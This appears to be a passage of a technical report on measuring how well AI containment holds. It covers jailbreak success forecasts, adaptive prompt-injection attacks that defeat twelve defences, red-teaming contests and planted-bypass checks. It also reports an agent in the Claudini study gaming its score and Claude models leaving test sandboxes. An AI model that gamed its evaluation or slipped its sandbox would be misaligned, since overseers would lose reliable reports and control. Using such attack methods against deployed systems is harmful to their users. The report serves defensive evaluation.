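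Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law from the variation between targets. Write ASR@N for the attack success rate at N attempts per target, and suppose each target has its own fixed chance θ of giving way to an attempt. The target survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Feng and colleagues assume that θ varies across targets according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the survival probability over that distribution gives the share of targets still unbroken:

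1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ C × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is the first bracket. The approximation holds for large N.

The exponent is α because the hardest targets control the curve. After N attempts, most targets with θ well above 1/N have fallen, and the survivors are mostly those with θ below 1/N. In a Beta distribution, the share of targets below 1/N shrinks as N^(−α). Ten times as many attempts therefore multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−α). A small α means that many targets are nearly unbreakable and the success rate rises slowly. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

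The constant C depends on β, which adds another source of error. Dividing the formula at N by the same formula at a smaller, tested budget n removes it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attacker breaks 20% of targets at 100 attempts, and α is 0.1. At 10,000 attempts, the unbroken share is 80% × (1/100)^0.1, or about 50%, so the success rate is also about 50%. With α = 0.4, the success rate would be 87%, and if all targets were equally hard, it would be practically 100%. The forecast depends heavily on α, which testers estimate by fitting a Beta distribution to the number of successes against each target. They therefore have to keep attacking a target after first breaking it, because a record of only whether each target ever broke doesn't contain enough information.

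### How far the forecasts hold

To check the method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of the same 159 requests, using three kinds of attack, two models and two graders. They then forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts from a sample of 100 per request. The mean error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method takes each request's observed success frequency as its true chance, and so treats every request that survived the first 100 attempts as unbreakable. Its mean error was 12.04 points. The worst of the new forecasts was about 6 points too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts tend to be too low.

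Their data also include a case where the budget determines which of two attacks succeeds more often, so testing with single attempts would misidentify the stronger attack at larger budgets. With one attempt each against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that weakens refusals, did better than random text changes. The fitted distributions imply success rates of about 27% and 15%. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, and at 1,000 they led by 93% to 75%. The random changes had an α of 0.37, against 0.16 for ADV-LLM.

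When the total number of attempts is fixed, it's usually better to add targets than to make more attempts on each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 targets.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed exponent. In Biroli's model, there are fewer extremely hard targets than a Beta distribution implies, so the exponent keeps growing with the number of attempts. Biroli attacked two small open models with 400 harmful requests, fitted both laws to the first 100 attempts and compared their forecasts with the results up to 10,000 attempts. The Beta forecast of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other, while Biroli's was off by about 1.2 on both. A human audit found that only 14% of the answers the main grader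 had flagged on one model were actually harmful, but Biroli's law also did better with a stricter grader.

If Biroli is right, a forecast with a fixed α will usually understate what a very persistent attacker can do, and Feng and colleagues found errors in that direction. A forecast to ten times the tested budget has reasonable support, at least for attacks that repeat with random variation. By a hundred times the budget, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of distribution, and nobody has settled which one is right for large commercial models.

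### When every attempt has failed

All these forecasts need some successful attacks to work from. A developer whose tests produced none can't make these forecasts, and very different boundaries can produce that same result.

Suppose two boundaries are each tested with 100 attempts on each of 100 targets. Behind the first, one target in 200 is easy to break and the rest are impossible to break. Behind the second, every attempt on any target has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. Both boundaries have about a 61% chance of a test with no successful attempts. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts per target would break 0.5% of targets behind the first boundary and 39% behind the second. With 100,000 attempts per target, the attacker would break 0.5% behind the first and 99% behind the second.

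Feng and colleagues' method can't distinguish these cases. If every count is zero, the fit keeps improving as the assumed success chances approach zero, whether by lowering α or raising β. No pair of values is best, and the fit moves towards the useless conclusion that no attacker ever succeeds. With a success rate of zero, the shorter formula becomes 1 − (n/N)^α, and the data don't determine α. At 100 times the tested budget, the formula gives 4.5% if α is 0.01 and 99% if α is 1.

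A clean result still sets a weak upper limit. For the email assistant, the bound was 0.75% at a budget of 50 emails per mailbox. An attacker with 5,000 emails per mailbox has the equivalent of 100 trials on each one. If the trials were all alike and the attacker learned nothing from failing, the success rate at the larger budget could be anywhere from zero to 1 − 0.9925^100, or 53%. An attacker who learns from failures could exceed that.

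Even with some successes, a success rate that has a ceiling can be hard to distinguish from one that is still rising slowly. Suppose an attacker breaks 29 of 159 targets within 50 attempts and 32 within 100. Perhaps nearly all the remaining targets are unbreakable, and the success rate will stop at around 21%. But a power law with α of about 0.034 also fits both numbers, and it predicts 32% at 10,000 attempts and 41% at a million. One version of Feng and colleagues' model assumes that a share π of targets can never be broken, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. Estimating π separately from α requires data from budgets at which the two curves clearly differ.

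Testing procedures can also make attacks appear to reach a limit that doesn't exist. Hughes and colleagues found that attack success rates against Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off at high budgets. Their program stopped attacking a request once the automatic grader recorded a success. If human reviewers later overruled the grader, the request was counted as unbroken, even though the program had not used the rest of its budget. They warn that the resulting plateau "incorrectly suggests a performance limit".

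### Measuring chances too small to count

A developer with access to a model's internals can learn more from failed attempts than the fact that they failed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so a harmful answer can have a measurable chance of appearing even if it never appears in the test.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a small test can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any attack technique. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing its most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

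Since generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an old method for estimating the probability of rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, sampled answers from the altered model and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/200 of a success. The estimate is the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the sampled answers x, where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the answer under the original and altered models. With 500 samples, they could estimate chances of around one in 10,000. At that rate, counting harmful answers in 500 samples from the original model would find none about 95% of the time.

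In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how effective the best of the next 100,000 attacks will be if 1,000 have already failed. For most of their experiments, they computed the probability p that each attack would produce a specified harmful output, directly from the model's own probabilities. They then extrapolated from only the ten most effective attacks. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests how the tail of the distribution should behave. Under the assumption that Jones and colleagues make, −log p for the best of n attacks falls as a power of n.

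For example, suppose the best attack in 100 works once in a million tries, and the best in 1,000 works once in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Each further tenfold increase in the number of attacks should reduce it by a third again, to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The best attack in 100,000 should therefore work about 1.7% of the time, even though a test of 1,000 attacks with one try each would almost certainly have recorded no successes.

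Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 attacks to forecast the strongest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Relying on ten attacks makes the forecast sensitive to which ones happened to be in the sample. The forecast also covers only further attacks generated in the same way, not those of an attacker who adapts to the model.

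Both methods suit learned boundaries. They need probabilities, which outside testers often can't see and which a permission rule doesn't have, because it either blocks a given action or allows it. For the email assistant, these methods could estimate how often the model would try to send the forecast to a stranger, but not whether the recipient rule can be bypassed.

### Rankings at equal budgets

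Published attacks usually use different budgets, which makes their success rates hard to compare. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reran five attacks that work through a conversation instead of a single message. In one round, each attack kept its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model. In the other, every attack had at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The results on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as percentages of 159 harmful requests, were as follows.

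| Attack | Original budget | 10 exchanges | 10 exchanges, three graders agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5 | 80.5 | 44.7 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 59.8 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 19.5 |

With the smaller budget, XTeaming fell from second place to fourth and Crescendo drew level with FITD. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half, probably because it relies on switching to a new approach when one fails. On GPT-5, FITD moved from second place to first, because its success rate dropped only from 71.1% to 65.4% while CoA's dropped from 81.1% to 45.9%.

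In the last column, both the grader and the budget change, and the attacks' ranking shifts more than it did when only the budget changed. FITD's lead on GPT-5 also depended on a lenient grader. When three graders had to agree, its success rate was 7.6%, the lowest of the five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success rates partly measure how much the attacker was allowed to search.

### What to count

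Attempts are the easiest unit to count, but one attempt might be a single email and another a conversation of 50 exchanges. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over N attempts is meaningful only if the attack, the target or the target's defences vary between attempts. It recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

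The number of attempts also doesn't measure how effective each one is. Hughes and colleagues reached a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about 6,000 randomly altered requests. When they added a second known technique, they needed only 274 to reach the same rate. A claim that a model withstands 1,000 attempts could therefore be true for an attacker who only alters requests randomly but badly wrong for one who uses both techniques.

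Counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, accounts for the length of each attempt. If the second technique made each request 22 times as long, its apparent advantage would disappear. But a count of tokens sent to the target leaves out preparation. ADV-LLM was trained before its first attempt on GPT-4.1-mini, and an attacker can practise on a private copy of an open model for as long as they like. Total computing time would include this work if the tester recorded it.

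A budget in dollars covers both preparation and attempts, and customers can compare it with what a thief might gain. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of a run with 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o at $9, with a success rate of 50%. Prices change quickly, so the budget needs a date and preferably the underlying token count. It also doesn't account for limits that money can't easily remove, such as a provider closing the attacker's account after a few suspicious messages.

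Expert hours are a sensible measure of search effort when people do the searching, but they don't account for differences in skill and tools. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on Claude Fable 5.1 included over 6,500 requests, or about one every 40 seconds, which suggests that software did much of the work. Another team could spend the same 74 hours typing a few hundred requests by hand. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Those totals average roughly 600 attempts per person and 19,000 per model, but averages also leave out differences in skill, and a few very good contestants may matter more than the number of attempts.

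It therefore helps to report the budget in at least two units, as Anthropic did with hours and requests, and to base its size on the threat model. For the email assistant, the size would depend on how many messages an attacker could send before somebody noticed. If the mail system blocks a sender after 20 suspicious messages, a budget of 50 emails per mailbox is more than an attacker with one address could send, but an attacker with 100 addresses could send 2,000.

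Reporting success rates at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, shows readers whether the rate is still rising. Feng and colleagues also suggest reporting how many attempts it takes to break a set share of targets. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted that random text changes would need 466 attempts to break 95% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, and the actual number was 484. For another attack on the same model, they predicted 382 and the actual number was 320.

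## Choosing the attack methods

A containment claim has to include the attack method as well as the search budget, because how much an attacker can achieve with a given budget depends on how they produce each attempt.

### Five kinds of method and what they need

A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the boundary under test. For prompt injection, many testers use the set that comes with AgentDojo, a hand-written template into which the tester inserts the malicious task. AgentDojo is a test environment in which an agent does simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Static sets take little effort to run, and a tester can rerun the same texts on the next version of a product. But the defence's builders also have the list and can tune or train the defence on it.

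Generic automated optimisation replaces the list with a program that searches for text that works, using an algorithm written for another target. Greedy Coordinate Gradient needs access to the target model's internals to calculate which pieces of text to swap. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needs only the target model's replies. One language model writes candidate attacks, a second scores the replies, and the program drops the weaker candidates.

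Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted both algorithms to AgentDojo. On a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and Greedy Coordinate Gradient 24.1%, even though the latter had far more access to the model. The researchers attribute its lower success rate to unstable optimisation at practical compute budgets. With TAP, attacker models with safety training sometimes refused to write the attacks. Testers who find no successful attacks with a generic tool should check that the tool was working before they trust the result.

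Adaptive search uses similar programs but adapts them to the boundary being tested. The tester might tell the attacking model how the filter works, show it the filter's confidence score, or change what counts as progress. Reinforcement learning also retrains the attacking model on its own results. This requires more computing power, a model that will write attacks, and an automatic score that the model can't raise without making real progress.

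Human testers need pay, a usable interface and some feedback. They are slow and vary enormously in skill, but they can change their whole approach when something looks odd.

### The loop that the methods share

Nasr and colleagues describe all the methods except static sets as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them against the target, selects the most promising and updates whatever produces the next batch. Against the email assistant, a program might propose eight emails, score each by how close the assistant came to sending the forecast, keep the best two and ask a language model to improve them. Human attackers follow much the same steps less formally.

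If the score guiding the search records only success or failure, and every attempt fails, the search program has nothing to learn from and can only guess. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave their search program the target's written output, along with a rating from 1 to 10 by a separate critic model. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports that the number of queries an attacker needs is almost exactly inversely proportional to the information each reply reveals. A system may therefore pass a test only because the attacker saw very little, so the threat model has to state what the attacker sees after each attempt.

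### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The defences were of four types. Three add text to the model's instructions: Spotlighting marks off trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording optimised to discourage harmful answers. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on a secret, such as a hidden key that the model has to repeat.

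For each defence, the team picked the method it thought most likely to work. It attacked eight defences with a search program on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using at most 800 queries per scenario. The program kept a pool of candidate attacks and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the promising ones, eight at a time. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. The team attacked the other four defences with reinforcement learning, running 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case. It gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper describing each defence. For comparison, a standard run of Greedy Coordinate Gradient takes 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in all.

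These are the success rates, in percent, of AgentDojo's static template and the search program on two of the four underlying models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
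| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show that a zero success rate for a static attack can be weak evidence that a defence works. The template never worked on that model, even with no defence, so a vendor could have put any filter in front of the model and truthfully reported that no attack got through.

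The most quoted contrasts involve MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for the static attacks, but the search program reached 96%. With Spotlighting added, the rates were 1% for the static attacks and 99% for the search. That 1% depends heavily on the underlying model, since the static attacks succeeded 28% of the time when Spotlighting was used with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

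Reinforcement learning did at least as well. It succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and it got past Data Sentinel every time.

PIGuard held up best, at 71%. But with it in place, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%, so some of the protection came with the loss of legitimate material.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test all 12 defences on the same benchmarks, so their results can't be used to rank all 12. They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on these would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence about learned boundaries and provide little information about defences that rely on program design.

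### The same mistake with image classifiers

The same problem arose earlier with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven of them worked by scrambling the gradient, the signal that attack programs follow to find errors. This hid the errors without removing them, and attacks designed around the scrambling got past all seven defences, at least in part. Researchers then began testing their own new defences with adaptive attacks, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences that had been tested this way. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026),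 the approaches that have survived have drawbacks or offer only narrow protection. One trains the classifier on attacks, which reduces its ordinary accuracy somewhat. Another gives provable guarantees, but these typically don't cover all the changes that are too small for a person to notice.

The thirteen failures are a reason to ask who ran an adaptive test. The people who built a defence know it best, but they have already fixed the weaknesses they could think of.

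### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge without knowing which defences they faced. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%.

A scenario counted as broken by the human participants if any one of up to several hundred people broke it, while the program had a single run at each. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. So the result is good evidence that many independent searchers beat one, but much weaker evidence that a typical skilled person beats a program.

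By July 2026, one program had far outperformed human testers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning against a group of models that were learning to resist it. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from a public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. The post doesn't report how long either side searched or how many attempts it made, so the gap may partly be due to GPT-Red trying more attacks.

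OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but a different attacker could do much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a higher average success rate, 3.77%, when the attacks reached the same model through tools and outside content. The 3.77% figure is the relevant one for the email assistant, because its attackers write to the mailbox and never to the chat window.

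### Public competitions

The security company Gray Swan runs the largest contests. The first big one for AI agents took place in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, or roughly one success in 29 attempts. The contest covered 22 models and 44 scenarios, and every model eventually failed on every kind of behaviour tested.

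The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a static set and ran it on 19 models, two of which hadn't been in the contest. Most of the models failed on nearly all behaviours within 10 to 100 tries. A static set can be a severe test if skilled attackers wrote it recently, but it won't stay severe. OpenAI reports that one class of attack found by an early version of GPT-Red worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

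In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts in the later competition that CAISI helped to analyse. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate per attempt on Claude Opus 4.5, participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

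Participants could switch between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That reasoning covers what the attackers could see but not their skill, and more skilled attackers could succeed more often. GPT-Red's 84% came from a copy of the same contest.

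After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI highlights the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Hofer and colleagues similarly found that automated attacks using text optimised on small open models failed on GPT-5.

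Testers can easily judge an attack collection by checking which models its attacks have already broken. They may learn almost nothing about a strong model from a thousand attacks gathered from weak ones. The attacks may also be less varied than they look. In the 2026 data, one template worked with minor edits in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so a large set built from it would provide far fewer independent trials than its size suggests.

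Gray Swan has continued the contest, with further rounds through August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, also describes a three-week bug bounty aimed at agents as companies deploy them. The bounty should avoid one weakness of the earlier rounds, which was that participants attacked simulated settings.

### Attack algorithms written by AI

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because someone has to tailor each one to the defence. AI agents have since taken over part of that work. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms, their past results and a script that scored new algorithms under a fixed computing budget. The agent read the results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and repeated this for about a hundred rounds. Each algorithm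 was a program that searches for attack texts, so the agent did not write the texts itself.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that screens requests for other models. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best of the published algorithms got 47.5% of those past the screen. The agent's first run produced an algorithm that got 75% past. A second run, without access to the first run's findings, produced a very different algorithm that got 80% past.

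The other target was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82%. The agent had never worked on MetaSecAlign or on prompt injection. It had developed the algorithm on three unrelated models by trying to make them produce random strings.

The algorithms need the target's internals, so they don't apply directly to a commercial model behind an interface. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods, and the agent did far worse when it started with only one of them. Late in one run, it also began to game the score, for instance by searching for lucky random seeds. This improved its results on the practice request but not on the held-out ones. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do,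 which seems right, especially as stronger models have come out since.

Tramèr and colleagues' point about tailoring also still holds in part. *Claudini* cites a benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, in which agents tried to break published image-classifier defences one by one. The best agents succeeded on 75% of the exercises written as puzzles but only 21% of the real defences.

Even so, the standard for a strong test has risen. *Claudini* proposes that surviving attacks developed by AI agents should be the minimum for any credible claim of robustness. This is hard to dispute for open models and for developers testing their own, because an agent working largely unattended outperformed every published algorithm it started from. Reporting that Greedy Coordinate Gradient failed at its default settings now rules out very little. A useful report would state which model did the attack research, the date,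 the computing budget and the existing attacks the model could draw on. The developer would also hide some targets from the agent until the end, so that gaming the score isn't mistaken for success.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues think a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. They want to find out whether a defence works at all, rather than how much effort it takes to break. They think a defence offers no real security if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of graphics processors for 24 hours, even if it stops many casual attackers. Computer security practitioners have also long assumed an informed attacker, partly because designs rarely stay secret.

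Other researchers focus on the attackers a product is likely to face. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every attack the same limited access and fixed query budgets, on the grounds that real attackers pay for each query and risk detection if they send too many suspicious ones. Earlier, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examined whether image classifier defences that fail against a fully informed attacker might still hold against a weaker one.

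In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) call the tests by Nasr and colleagues a valuable stress test, but object that they often relied on human guidance and so are hard to reproduce. They also describe the attacker in those tests as having access to the model's weights, but only the gradient attack on RPO needed the model's internals. The *AutoDojo* attacker doesn't know which defence it faces, sees only how often each injection succeeds, and gets six rounds of improvement.

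Even this modest attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but it reached only 7.7% against the rule-based defence Progent on the same model. The user's request also made a large difference. PIGuard let through 17% of attacks when the user had spelled out the task and 54% when the user had told the agent to do whatever some document asked. A test with only precise requests would have made the filter look much better than it is.

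The limited tests can still reveal a defence's weaknesses, but it is harder to tell whether the limits they assume will hold outside the test. One such limit is that the attacker doesn't know the defence's design. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search program beat MELON 76% of the time without information about it and 95% of the time with full information, so keeping the design secret helped a little.

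A cap on queries is another limit, but an attacker who can practise elsewhere may not need many. OpenAI let GPT-Red rehearse on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. Attacks practised on small models failed against GPT-5, but those models were poor copies of it. If anyone can buy the product, attackers can easily get a close copy, and the developer should assume that they have one.

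The two sides are partly defending different claims. If the email assistant's developer runs AgentDojo's template and nothing gets through, the result supports the claim that no successful attack was found among those texts. The test is worth repeating after each update, but it doesn't measure how often attackers who write their own emails would succeed. A clean result against a generic tool covers attackers who would run the same tool unchanged.

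The developer's 400 trials with hired testers go further, because they support a rate claim about informed people with 50 emails each. They don't cover an attacker like GPT-Red. If such an attacker later succeeded with thousands of emails, the developer's rate claim would still hold, but any claim that the assistant is "robust to prompt injection" would be false. If the attacker failed, the developer could make a much stronger claim, but still only about a rate.

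A stronger attacker can also miss attacks that a weaker one finds. AutoDojo did worse than the static template against some defences that were already weak, because Ma and colleagues required its injections to differ from the ones it started with. Nasr and colleagues' search program also failed to break scenarios that people broke. A developer with an expensive attacker should still run the cheap tests, and count a target as broken if any method breaks it.

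## Checking that the test could have detected a bypass

A test records zero bypasses when the boundary holds, but also when the attack program crashes, the contained AI never tries to get out, the grader misses a successful bypass, information leaves through an unmonitored channel, or the system is too restricted to do anything. Testers need separate checks to tell these cases apart.

### Attacks that never ran

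Suppose the email assistant reads only the first 2,000 characters of each message, and the testers' attack text starts after that. The attack never reaches the assistant, and the log records 400 failures. The log would also record 400 failures if the send function were down during the test, or if the model used to write the attacks refused and the test program mailed its refusal to the assistant. Hofer and colleagues' attacker models sometimes refused in this way.

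The simplest check is to run the same attack with the boundary removed. For the email assistant, the testers would switch off the mail filter and the recipient rule and resend the same emails. If the forecast now gets out, the testers know that the emails arrived, the send function worked and the grader can recognise at least one kind of success. If the forecast still doesn't get out, the original clean result is no evidence about the boundary. Sargsyan's sandbox test passes this check, while AgentDojo's static template fails it on GPT-5 Mini.

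An attack can pass this check and still be too weak to find a hole in a working boundary. Testing for that requires a planted bypass, which is a weakness added on purpose. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They modified each classifier slightly so that every test image had an altered version that would fool it. Any attack that found none had to be faulty or weak. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack in the original evaluation failed this test, while stronger attacks that break those defences passed it. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because it shows only that the attack can find a weakness that was certain to be there.

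*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) treats this as a debugging problem and proposes automatic checks for attacks that have gone wrong. It also warns that combining several attacks may not help, since each could have its own subtle faults.

### Six planted bypasses out of ten

Suppose a colleague plants ten weaknesses in the email assistant, and the testers find six of them and no real ones. This suggests that the testers find 60% of bypasses, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. Even if they had found all ten, a detection rate as low as 69% would still be plausible.

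If real bypasses are as easy to find as planted ones, and the testers find or miss each one independently, they would miss all k real bypasses with probability 0.4^k, which is 6.4% for three and 2.6% for four. By the usual 5% convention, the result rules out four or more real bypasses but not three. At a detection rate of 26%, it wouldn't rule out even nine.

Finding no bypass should also change belief only modestly. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the assistant had exactly one real bypass and a 50% probability that it had none should lower the first probability to 0.4/1.4, or 29%. With a detection rate of 26%, they should lower it to about 42%.

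Another common calculation estimates the total number of real bypasses by dividing the number found by the detection rate. If the testers had found three, the estimate would be 3/0.6, or five, with two still undiscovered. When testers find none, the estimate is zero at any detection rate, so the calculation is useless for a clean result.

All of this probably flatters the testers, because planted bypasses tend to be easier to find:

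- People can plant only the weaknesses they can imagine, and testers with similar training will imagine many of the same ones.
- Real bypasses have already survived the developer's own review and any earlier tests, which removed the obvious ones.
- A planted weakness is usually a single fault, such as an outside address on the list of permitted recipients, while a real one may need several unusual conditions at once.
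- Testers who know that there are ten to find will keep looking when they would otherwise have stopped.

If real bypasses are half as easy to find as planted ones, the detection rate is 30%, and someone who saw a 50% chance of a bypass before the test should lower it to 41% after the test finds none.

A developer can make the plants more realistic by restoring old bypasses it has fixed. These were real weaknesses, but they may be easier to find than those nobody has found yet. It also helps if someone outside the test team chooses the plants and doesn't reveal how many there are. The report should describe any plants the testers missed. If all four missed plants involved attachments, the clean result is weak evidence about attachments, even if the testers did well elsewhere.

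### An AI that never tried

If the attacker is the contained AI itself, the chance of a bypass is the chance that it attempts one multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If either chance is low, the test may find no bypass.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs in a sandbox without a bypass, and tries to get out in 2% of them. The upper bound on bypasses is 0.3% of runs, if later runs are like these. But the agent made only 20 attempts, so the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 13.9%. If a different task led the agent to try in half of its runs, up to 7% of runs could end in a bypass.

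Anthropic has measured how often its models try to leave a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test, Siren, that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with a resource outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. According to Faisal, the outside resource may be a password, a file or something resembling an internet service, and the instructions never permit the model to leave. Faisal also reports that Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards it adds to its products.

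Siren records whether the model tries to reach outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether that use goes beyond any reasonable reading of the task, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were only 0.6% to 1.6%. The older Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had rates of misaligned use of 25.8% and 12.7%.

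These measures are easy to confuse. A Wired story, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), reports that the newer models "fell for the honeypot" 0.6% to 1.6% of the time. These figures cover only misaligned use, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). For a claim that a sandbox keeps an agent in, the relevant range is 21% to 32%, because the sandbox should stop every crossing, even harmless ones.

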